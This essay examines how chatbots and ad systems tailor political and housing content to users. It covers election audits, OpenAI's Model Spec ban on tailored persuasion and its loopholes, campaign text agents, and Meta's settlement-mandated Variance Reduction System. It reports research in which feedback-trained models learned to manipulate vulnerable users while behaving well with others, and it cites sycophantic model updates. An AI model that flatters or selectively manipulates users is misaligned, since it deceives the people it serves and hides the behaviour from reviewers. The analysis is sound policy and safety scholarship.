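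*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes an earlier and much larger project, in which American researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million answers. According to *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, an article about the study in the Polish magazine Polityka, when a question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", models kept to the facts but chose different arguments and information. When asked about health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stressed wider access and affordability to a Democrat, and market solutions and lower costs to a Republican.

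Two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that the effect depends heavily on the system and on what its memory contains. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking their question and twice pressing for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok agreed only with conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else, though it did not simply agree with them. Almost any output rule would accept either a polite refusal or a reasoned answer, so the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares how often each group of users received each response.

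Timoneda writes the behaviour of such a system as π(e, s, τ | u, t), the probability of each combination of engaging with the question (e), taking a stance (s) and conveying something indirectly (τ), given the user's politics (u) and the topic (t). If the probabilities are the same for every u, the user's politics make no difference. The function π is a selection policy, and one conversation is a single draw from it for a single u.

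Hagar's *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined how memories about a user affect the sources that models cite. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the midterms, each time with a short memory that Hagar had written. The search results stayed the same whatever the memory said. When the memory stated a preference for a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, shifted citations toward right-leaning sources. The memory about distrust also led to a 6.3-point increase in citations of sources that carried misinformation or conspiracy theories.

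The Princeton researchers, by contrast, found no change in the lean of ChatGPT's sources. This might be because few people's real memories are likely to contain a sentence as direct as the ones Hagar wrote, or because ChatGPT runs its own searches under instructions that outsiders can't see. Memory could still change the sources for someone whose memories mention a distrust of newspapers, even if it doesn't for most people.

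### A selection policy that nobody wrote

Training can teach a chatbot to please each user in a different way, even if no developer writes a rule telling it to. Developers commonly have people rank several answers to the same request, train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The usual explanation, which Timoneda gives, is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree. Researchers call the chatbot's tendency to agree *sycophancy*.

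Agreement of this kind varies between users because it depends on what each user thinks. The variation can increase if the feedback comes from users themselves. Suppose 2 users in 100 are especially susceptible to flattery. Among ordinary users, 70 per cent approve of a balanced answer and 40 per cent approve of a flattering one. Among susceptible users, 30 per cent approve of the balanced answer and 90 per cent approve of the flattering one.

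- If the chatbot always gives the balanced answer, it gets 68.6 + 0.6 = 69.2 approvals per hundred users.
- If it always flatters, it gets 39.2 + 1.8 = 41.0.
- If it flatters only the susceptible users, it gets 68.6 + 1.8 = 70.4.

Provided the chatbot can tell from the conversation who is susceptible, training that rewards approval will push it towards the last policy, even if nobody intends this. The policy is also hard to notice, because a reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

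In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Extra safety training, or having another model filter out bad replies during training, helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were programs with built-in weaknesses, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

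In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In a 2026 *Science* paper reported by CJR, users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again, which the researchers called a "perverse incentive" for developers.

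When Jain and colleagues gave models a memory profile of the user, the share of personal advice in which the model found no fault with the user rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. The share did not change significantly for the newer GPT 5.1, so developers can apparently limit this effect.

No one has shown that ChatGPT's slanted election answers come from training on approval. The instructions telling the model to use memories might be enough to produce them. The model might also have learned from its training text that people with certain interests tend to hold certain views. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step is responsible.

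### Users who want answers that fit them

Many people would see the Princeton result as the feature working as intended. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. He wanted it to compare the candidates by those standards, and an answer that ignored them would have been less useful to him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended this kind of personalization. He thinks ChatGPT should start from the middle, but that if a user asks for a conservative version, "it should reflect you".

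In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people each discussed a controversial topic with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. This is good evidence that people like agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreeing assistants were more competent. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings like these would teach it to agree with its users.

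People may value tailored responses less when the tailoring happens in the background. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study over several sessions, participants whose chatbot used memory found its responses no more appropriate, and the chatbot no more competent, than the control group did. They also had no more regret about sharing information or about their decisions.

Some of the slant in the Princeton audit could come from ChatGPT fitting its answers to users' concerns rather than their conclusions. If ChatGPT remembers that someone has small children, it might reasonably spend more of an answer on childcare, and a judge might then score that answer as leaning Democratic. That explanation works less well for the voting-advice questions, which already stated what the user cared about most, and where Democrats' answers still moved the furthest. It works badly for a question about what happened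 at a rally, because the speaker's supporters and opponents are asking about the same events.

Johnson also knew which criteria ChatGPT was fitting its answers to, because he had just typed them. With memory on, someone who asks about a rally has given no criteria and may not know that an old conversation is affecting the reply. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

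Such a voter at least has the switch Zittrain wanted for news feeds, since ChatGPT lets users turn memory off and ask again. But they would learn very little from one comparison. On the local news questions, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38 per cent of the time, while two answers under the same setting did so 24 per cent of the time. A voter who got two different accounts of a rally would usually be unable to tell whether memory or chance had caused the difference.

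## OpenAI's ban on tailored political persuasion and the campaign chatbots of 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for handling politics. The slant that memory adds to ChatGPT's election answers seems to conflict with one of them. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Another of the Spec's rules covers people who want to use a model to change someone else's politics.

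### What the rule forbids

In the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids the model to provide advice or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". It gives three examples of forbidden requests: advice on how to turn Indian voters against their government, an advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears of the Chinese Communist Party, and a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

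Although the word "manipulate" suggests a trick, the third request specifies only a group and a position to argue for, so a letter made up of honest reasons would apparently break the rule too. When the subject is politics, OpenAI treats aiming an argument at a named group as enough to violate it. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, ranked personalization as the lowest risk and used "manipulative" only for text that exploits biases or misrepresents information.

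The model may still write political persuasion for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, party or candidate. If a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, OpenAI wants the model to write it.

OpenAI has placed this rule at the Spec's "root" level, so even the company's own system messages can't override it. Users and developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can't change it either, though they can change many of the Spec's other instructions. The rule dates back to at least the February 2025 version, where Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the top-level rules. OpenAI says it wants to be cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive, but it is also looking for ways to let them engage with more political content.

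The public may disagree with OpenAI about where to draw such lines. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views of various replies with a model's rankings based on the Spec. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time, but the disagreements clustered around a few kinds of speech, including political content.

OpenAI makes a wider commitment at the start of the Spec, in what it calls its red-line principles. It will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. This commitment covers uses, so it could apply to the 2016 "Deterrence" list even if every advertisement sent to the people on it had been written for the general public. But a model given only a request for an advertisement can't determine who will receive it.

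### A father who asks to have his mind changed

Some of the Spec's examples are easy to judge from the request alone. One user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Another wants social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British people aged 18 to 25 by emphasizing their economic anxieties. Both requests name their target, and the model should decline and offer to write something for a general audience.

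In a harder example, a 41-year-old man with two young daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He is especially interested in how AI will shape the country, and he asks the model to change his view so he can test his beliefs. OpenAI rejects a flat refusal as unhelpful. It also rejects a reply that begins "Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy", because such replies would let anyone get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

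In the approved reply, the model tells him that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It then lists things to look at on AI policy and others that might interest him as a parent of young daughters. It ends with the general case Candidate Y's supporters make against X. OpenAI describes this as neutral information and general persuasive arguments, without tailored persuasion.

The reply is still tailored, since a retired farmer who made the same request would presumably get information about other subjects. OpenAI lets the model choose subjects that suit the father, which it treats as relevance. But the arguments must be the ones the model would give anybody, because fitting those to him would count as tailored persuasion.

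The choice of issues can also persuade. Suppose the father would care about four issues as a parent: childcare, schools, online safety and health care. Candidate X has the better record on the first two and Candidate Y on the others. A model that picks two of the four at random will pick both of Y's issues one time in six. A model trained or instructed to help Y will pick them every time, and it can describe both records accurately and neutrally. Either way, a reviewer would see neutral information on two issues that matter to parents.

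The rule also blocks a use that seems harmless. The father asked for arguments tailored to him, would know they were tailored, and wants them as a serious test of his opinion. The same conditions made the stop-smoking programs benign. OpenAI denies him these arguments because a campaign worker could type the same words about a voter she hoped to win over, and the model cannot tell the two apart.

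The approved reply may delay the campaign worker only briefly, because it lists subjects likely to interest the voter. In a new conversation, she can ask for a persuasive speech against Candidate X's AI policy for a general audience, which the rule allows, and send it to the voter.

### A campaign that does its own matching

A campaign doesn't need to describe its voters to the model. In the ballot example, the "yes" campaign could order four short messages for the general public, one for each argument in favour, and all four requests and messages would comply with the rule. With the weights in that table, the best single message, about either the rent cap or storm drains, would move the average voter by 3.5 points. If the campaign sends the rent-cap message to renters and the storm-drain message to homeowners, renters move by 6 points and homeowners by 5, an average of 5.5. The campaign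 gains the extra 2 points by matching messages to voters, which it can do with a list of addresses after the model has written the messages.

The persuasion experiments suggest that choosing among existing messages for each person may be more effective than writing new ones for them. Tappin and colleagues' system was more persuasive when it chose among finished advertisements, while GPT-4's messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment were no more persuasive when it wrote them for a described reader. The two experiments used different formats and issues, so they can't settle the question, but OpenAI may have banned the less effective kind of tailoring and left the other available to anyone with a voter list.

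Another gap comes from an exception elsewhere in the Spec. OpenAI files the political rule under "restricted content", and the Spec lets the model translate, paraphrase or correct such content when a user supplies it, as long as the model adds nothing of its own. A campaign could therefore write its own letter to a narrow group and have the model polish it. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little from a new version of it. This makes sense for dangerous instructions but less sense for a campaign that wants the same letter in six languages, because producing the versions is much of the work of reaching small groups.

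OpenAI also has usage policies, which are rules for customers rather than for the model. According to a note in the 2025 Spec, they prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. These policies could catch the campaign that does its own matching, because the company can look at everything a customer has requested. A thousand persuasive messages about one ballot measure would stand out, even if each one were unobjectionable by itself. But the campaign could split its requests between several accounts, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI would not see them.

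### How well models followed the rule

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against the specifications that AI developers publish, using language models to write test requests for each rule and judge the replies. The paper reports significant gaps in compliance, although developers promise that their models will follow these specifications. This general finding doesn't show how often a model breaks the rule on political manipulation.

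A low score on that rule would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model can fail either by tailoring persuasion or by refusing to help. In the father's case, OpenAI counts both the tailored attack on Candidate X and the flat refusal as violations. A model that writes targeted letters for anyone could score about the same as one that won't discuss elections, though only the first would be much use to a campaign.

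*SpecEval* dates from September 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models people used during the 2026 midterms. Newer models may follow the rule much better. But even a perfect score would only mean that the model handled each request correctly, and a test of this kind would not catch the campaign that ordered four general messages.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections. The company reorganized the document around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and honesty and transparency, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company again acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

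The ban on targeted political manipulation probably survived the revision. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found the red-line principles unchanged and the whole document similar in practice. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own list of changes and reports that OpenAI mainly removed detailed instructions about style. Neither account mentions a change to the political rule, but both concentrate on the main changes and could have left out a small change in its wording.

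The revision adds a section called "Consider context carefully", about how the model should use past conversations, memories and other information about the user. In an example from Infobae, someone comparing job offers has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. In another example, from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the model writes a birthday invitation for ramen and mini-golf without saying why there is no bar.

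OpenAI has set a stricter default for political questions. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the Spec's example, which Mowshowitz reproduces, a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The approved answer gives the views of the decision's supporters and critics, while the rejected one opens by saying that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

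The older ban on targeted manipulation stops a user from aiming the model at someone else, while this rule limits what the model does with its own profile of the person it is talking to. The new rule also allows requests like that of Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who told ChatGPT how he usually votes and asked it to judge the candidates by his standards. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, argues for the same distinction and describes a perspective that the user has chosen as "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can’t see".

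Clubic also reports a more demanding standard, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. Checking this requires comparing an answer with the one the same person would have got with memory off, so the standard works as a policy-level rule in a document made up mostly of output rules. The Princeton researchers had to collect four answers to each question to make roughly this comparison. In their second audit, about two weeks after the revision, memory still seemed to move answers towards the user's own party, though this could be chance. OpenAI may not yet have trained its models on the new text.

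The example of the committed Democrat doesn't test the standard very hard. The rejected answer is one-sided, so a reviewer could rule it out without knowing anything about the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would give the Democrat both sides, but with the critics' best argument and the supporters' weakest one. A Republican would get the reverse, and each answer would look like the approved one.

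The new instructions also conflict on whether the user should be able to see the tailoring. The job-hunter should see which assumption the model has made, yet, as Mowshowitz summarizes the section, the model should work remembered facts in "silently or naturally" when it can. That is tactful in the case of Leo's invitation. But if someone with small children asks about a budget bill and the model silently begins with childcare, they won't know that their answer differs from other people's. A sentence such as "I've started with childcare because you have mentioned your children" would fix that and barely lengthen the reply. It would also give reviewers something to look for in a single reply, though they still couldn't be sure that the model had given its real reason.

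OpenAI now also wants its models to adapt their style to each person, using that person's feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. This is usually only a convenience. In the heart-rate experiment, however, the chatbot that adapted its tone to the participant changed opinions more than the one that did not, though the adaptation may not have been the cause. If a friendlier or blunter style makes the same facts more convincing to a particular reader, a rule about presenting both sides won't remove that effect.

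Anthropic, a rival AI company, takes a different approach to influence. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it tells Claude to rely on legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments. Anthropic wants Claude to treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose its response as a policy for the whole group. This is close to asking about a selection policy, but the group includes only people who sent the same message, and a chatbot with memory can answer them differently based on their histories. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action. Outsiders can check a transcript against a rule of action more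 easily than they can check Claude's reasons for an answer.

### Campaigns that text back

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI agents to converse with voters by text message. The agents may discuss only material that the campaign has approved, and they draw on it to answer the concerns each voter raises. One firm reports more than 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations.

This is the library design of the older health programs, with a language model selecting the statements. A campaign lawyer can check every statement before the agent sends any texts, which reduces the risk that the agent will invent a policy. But this check does not show which voters will receive which statements. If the approved material included the water-tax cut and the pipe repairs from the earlier example, farmers could still hear about only one and city residents about only the other, even though the same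 person had approved both.

In these conversations, the voter does much of the selecting. It would be odd to call it manipulation when someone asks about childcare and gets the candidate's childcare policy. But the campaign chooses the opening text before the voter has asked anything, and that text reaches far more people. The firm's figures work out to one conversation for every 86 texts. Some of the 3 million texts were presumably replies within conversations, but even if each conversation used ten of them, only about one in 76 people who got an opening text went on to talk to the agent. If a campaign varied its opening texts by age or party, most of the selection would happen in those texts, without the voter's involvement.

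Under OpenAI's rule, a model should not take part in persuasion tailored to an individual voter. An agent that learned a voter had two daughters and used that fact to argue for its candidate would be giving roughly the reply that OpenAI rejected in the father's case. An agent that only stated the candidate's position on whatever the voter asked about would be harder to fault, because it would be answering a factual question. A reviewer who read one conversation could usually tell these two agents apart, but could not tell whether an agent had picked, from several relevant passages, the one that had worked best on similar voters.

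#### Disclosure and the logs

American disclosure rules don't fit text agents well. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice on a phone call counts as an artificial voice under a 1991 law, so such calls generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling doesn't cover written messages. Since 2019 California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote, though senders who disclose the bot are not liable. But the law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so an ordinary text message may not count.

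Telling voters that they are talking to a machine would be worthwhile anyway, because people may confide things to a volunteer that they would not want in a database. But voters would not learn from this that the campaign had tailored its messages to them, or what it had told their neighbours. A voter who gets a text from a campaign does already know which side the sender is on, which is one of the things a listener in Milgrom's argument has to know to discount what a speaker leaves out. A person asking ChatGPT about a rally doesn't have the same warning.

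The logs may matter more to a campaign than the conversations. A log records the voter's worries in their own words, which arguments they answered and where they stopped replying. A campaign could use it to decide whom to remind to vote, which passages to rewrite, or what to say to the same person next time. It could also train a model on thousands of logs to predict which passages work on which kinds of voters. The logs would give it the kind of response data that Tappin's system had, although the people who reply to a campaign's texts are unlikely to resemble those who ignore them.

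#### Is it just canvassing?

The obvious defence of these agents is that they do what canvassers have always done. A volunteer on the doorstep asks what matters to the voter and picks the most suitable points from a script. Most people regard this as a healthy part of politics. The agent may even be better in some ways, since it sticks to approved material while a tired volunteer may improvise. Rival campaigns can also buy similar agents, which makes this case different from a platform that reminds only one party's supporters to vote.

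This defence seems right for most single conversations. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because an agent applies the same selection policy in every conversation, and the campaign can change that policy for everyone overnight. Hundreds of volunteers with different views and habits choose arguments differently, and some would refuse to give a message they thought was unfair. The campaign also keeps a full transcript of the agent's conversations. Volunteers forget most of what they hear, and a note such as "undecided, worried about bills" records much less than a transcript in which the voter describes their debts.

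#### What the numbers leave out

The firm's figures count messages, and the firm has a product to sell. Independent evidence on whether the agents change votes is lacking, and experiments with paid participants allow only a rough estimate. Argyle and colleagues found that most of their AI messages and conversations moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. If one point meant one more supporter in every hundred people, which it often does not, 35,000 conversations would win over 875 to 1,400 people across all the firm's races. The 0.4 points that personalization added in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* would account for 140 of them. These numbers may be too high, since some voters who answer a campaign's text already support the candidate and others only want to complain.

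Campaigns could get a better answer on turnout fairly cheaply. A campaign with a list of 3 million voters could text all but a random 300,000, then compare turnout in the two groups once the state publishes its voting records, as the researchers did with Facebook's reminder. If about half of the people on the list vote, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect half the size of the one Facebook found in 2010. Because ballots are secret, the records can't show whether the texts changed anyone's choice of candidate. To learn that, the campaign would have to survey both groups, and many of the people who ignored its texts would ignore the survey too.

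## Meta's housing advertisements and a limit on who is shown them

OpenAI's rule covers what a model writes, so a campaign with a voter list can still choose who reads it. The US government has limited that choice for housing advertisements. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires the company to compare the people who see a housing advertisement with those who could have seen it, and to reduce differences in sex and estimated race.

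This is a policy-level rule, because a truthful, lawful advertisement for a flat can still reach very few Black people or very few white people.

### Same settings, different audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the words, the picture, the budget and a target audience. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Whenever it has a space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. The winner depends on the bids and on Facebook's predictions of how people will respond.

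In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested what this second stage does by itself, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. To test the effect of content, they ran different advertisements at the same time with the same budget and targeting. One for bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 per cent male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 per cent female.

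This could have happened because men clicked more on the first and women on the second. To check, the researchers made pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. When they targeted all American adults, the hidden pictures that stereotypically appeal to men reached an audience about 60 per cent male, and those that stereotypically appeal to women reached one about 45 per cent male. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would like them.

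Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, which do list race. They built a target audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook reports the regions where people saw an advertisement, so the researchers could infer race from region. They ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping the two sets of regions the second time, so that a regional preference for cheap houses would not look like a racial difference.

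The job advertisements reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 72 per cent white and 90 per cent male. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75 per cent Black. The housing advertisements showed little skew by sex but a good deal by race. An estimated 27 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy.

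These figures describe a small set of test advertisements, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that they hold for housing advertisements in general. They also do not think that skew is always wrong. Their advertisement for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80 per cent white, and the one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13 per cent white. Few people would object to that difference. Housing, jobs and credit are different because American law prohibits discrimination in marketing them.

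By the time of the study, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. This restriction doesn't affect the delivery stage and could make matters worse, because advertisers with fewer targeting options have to pick larger audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook.

### How Meta compares the two audiences

The Justice Department filed its complaint and the settlement together in June 2022 and described the case as its first against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether skewed ad delivery breaks the law when the advertiser's own choices are neutral.

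Meta agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System*. "Variance" here means the distance between two audiences, not the usual statistical quantity. The system measures it in four steps.

1. It identifies the *eligible audience*, which is everybody who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. In practice it uses a sample of up to 6,000 of them.
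2. It weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days. Suppose the audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw an average of 30 advertisements each and the men 20. The baseline is then 60 per cent women and 40 per cent men.
3. It counts how the showings of this advertisement were divided. Suppose women got 45 per cent and men 55 per cent.
4. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total: ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15 per cent. To match the baseline, 15 of every 100 showings would have to move from men to women.

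The system does the same for race, with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. The two housing advertisements at the extremes of the 2019 experiment had the same target audience, so they would have had about the same baseline. Their white shares were 22 points apart, so at least one of them must have been 11 points or more from it. (The experiment counted people rather than showings, so the comparison is only approximate.)

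#### Estimating race without storing it

Meta's user database does not record race, whether reported or inferred. The system estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines a person's surname and postal area.

Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a particular area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 67 per cent. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the probability is above 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black, with about a one in three chance of being wrong.

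Meta uses the labels only to produce totals, and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. It uses the sex that people enter in their profiles.

#### Correcting the delivery

An advertisement's auction score is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. The correction is a machine-learning module that raises or lowers the bid for each user while the advertisement is running, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of that user. The module never receives the user's race or sex, but the summary presumably contains information that correlates with them, because otherwise the module could not change the mix of people shown the advertisement. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a two-week live test in which both versions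 of the module reduced variance, and the version that could also lower bids seemed to do better than the one that could only raise them.

### Thresholds and the people who check them

The targets require Meta to keep a set share of housing advertisements within a 10 per cent variance from their baselines, and a smaller share within 5 per cent, so some advertisements can exceed both limits. Separate targets apply to advertisements with at least 300 showings and to those with more than 1,000.

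Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the government agreed to the choice. The court settles any dispute about what information Meta must hand over. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, either side could start a dispute procedure that could end in court. The table gives the targets and results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

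| Limit on variance | Target, 300 or more showings | Result | Target, over 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 per cent | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 per cent | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10 per cent | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5 per cent | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, but about one in seven of the larger advertisements was more than 10 per cent away from its baseline on race.

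Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is only partly reassuring because both used totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on invented data, and the process's counts for each racial group were within about 0.02 per cent of Guidehouse's. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off for assigning race from 50 to 60 per cent on the same data, the share of advertisements within each limit changed by about two percentage points or less in most cases. Meta beat all its targets on race by more than that.

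According to the Justice Department, the agreement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. The requirements bind Meta only until the agreement ends, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then or still applies the same thresholds. Meta has a reason to keep it, because the Fair Housing Act still applies and the government's promise not to sue over these practices was also limited to the agreement's term.

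### What the limit leaves out

The only outside test of the system on live advertisements is *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They advertised things like hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta requires all real housing advertisements to carry the label and they needed an unlabelled copy for comparison.

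In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured sex, variance was already within 5 per cent without the system. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, so the results may overstate how well the system works. But advertisements for very different products ended up with similar audiences, which is good evidence that it works.

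With Meta's system on, advertisements reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12.02 per cent more. For the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six cases. This can happen when a system meets its target by lowering bids for the group that sees an advertisement too often, without helping anyone in the other group. These drawbacks seem avoidable, since an alternative the researchers tried, which split the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

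Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it has no legal targets to meet. The hair advertisement reached an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 55 to 60 per cent Black when labelled as credit or employment, and 43 to 44 per cent Black when labelled as housing, so the voluntary version changed the audience much less.

Imana and colleagues also object that the settlement measures showings rather than the number of people reached. An advertisement that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has no variance if the baseline is half men and half women. The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all showings. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the 81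 per cent target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this.

The definitions leave two more gaps. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and family status. The system measures none of these, although its Hispanic category overlaps with national origin. A landlord's advertisement could therefore pass while reaching hardly any families with children. The system also measures sex and race separately. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the advertisement goes only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers. Its audience is half female and half Black, so it has no variance on either measure, although no Black woman has seen it.

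#### Who sees it and why

A more basic criticism is that the system changes who sees an advertisement without changing the predictions Meta's software uses to choose them. Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.05, and the strongest rival advertisement scores 0.20. The software predicts that one user has a 2 per cent chance of responding and another a 1 per cent chance. The advertisement scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the first user and 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15 for the second, so only the first sees it. If the correction multiplies the bid for the second user by 1.6, the score rises to 0.21 and they see it too. But the software still predicts that the second user is half as likely to respond, and that prediction may rest on the same stereotype.

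The system also still uses predictions to choose users within each group. If it needs to show a luxury rental to more Black users, it will tend to choose those who seem most likely to click. A Black user it predicts won't be interested may never see the ad, even though the group totals are acceptable.

This may be an acceptable drawback in a rule that people can check. The settlement requires a result, whereas Zittrain's proposed duty concerns a company's reasons, so Guidehouse can compare two sets of numbers without knowing why the software picked anyone.

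The agreement also requires Meta to keep active housing advertisements in a public library that anybody can search, so people the system misses can still find them. This is close to Titova's remedy of publishing all the messages, but it helps only people who think to search the library.

### Applying the limit to persuasion

The method would work well for the voting reminder. The eligible audience would be every adult user, and the groups would be supporters of each party. If the two sides were equal in size, a platform that reminded only one would have a variance of about 50 per cent. The method would also detect the bias in Epstein and colleagues' version, in which one side gets the reminder more often. If one party's supporters see it three times each and the other's once, the showings divide 75 to 25, a variance of 25 per cent. A count of people reached would not reveal this bias, so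 counting showings is an advantage here, although it is a weakness for housing.

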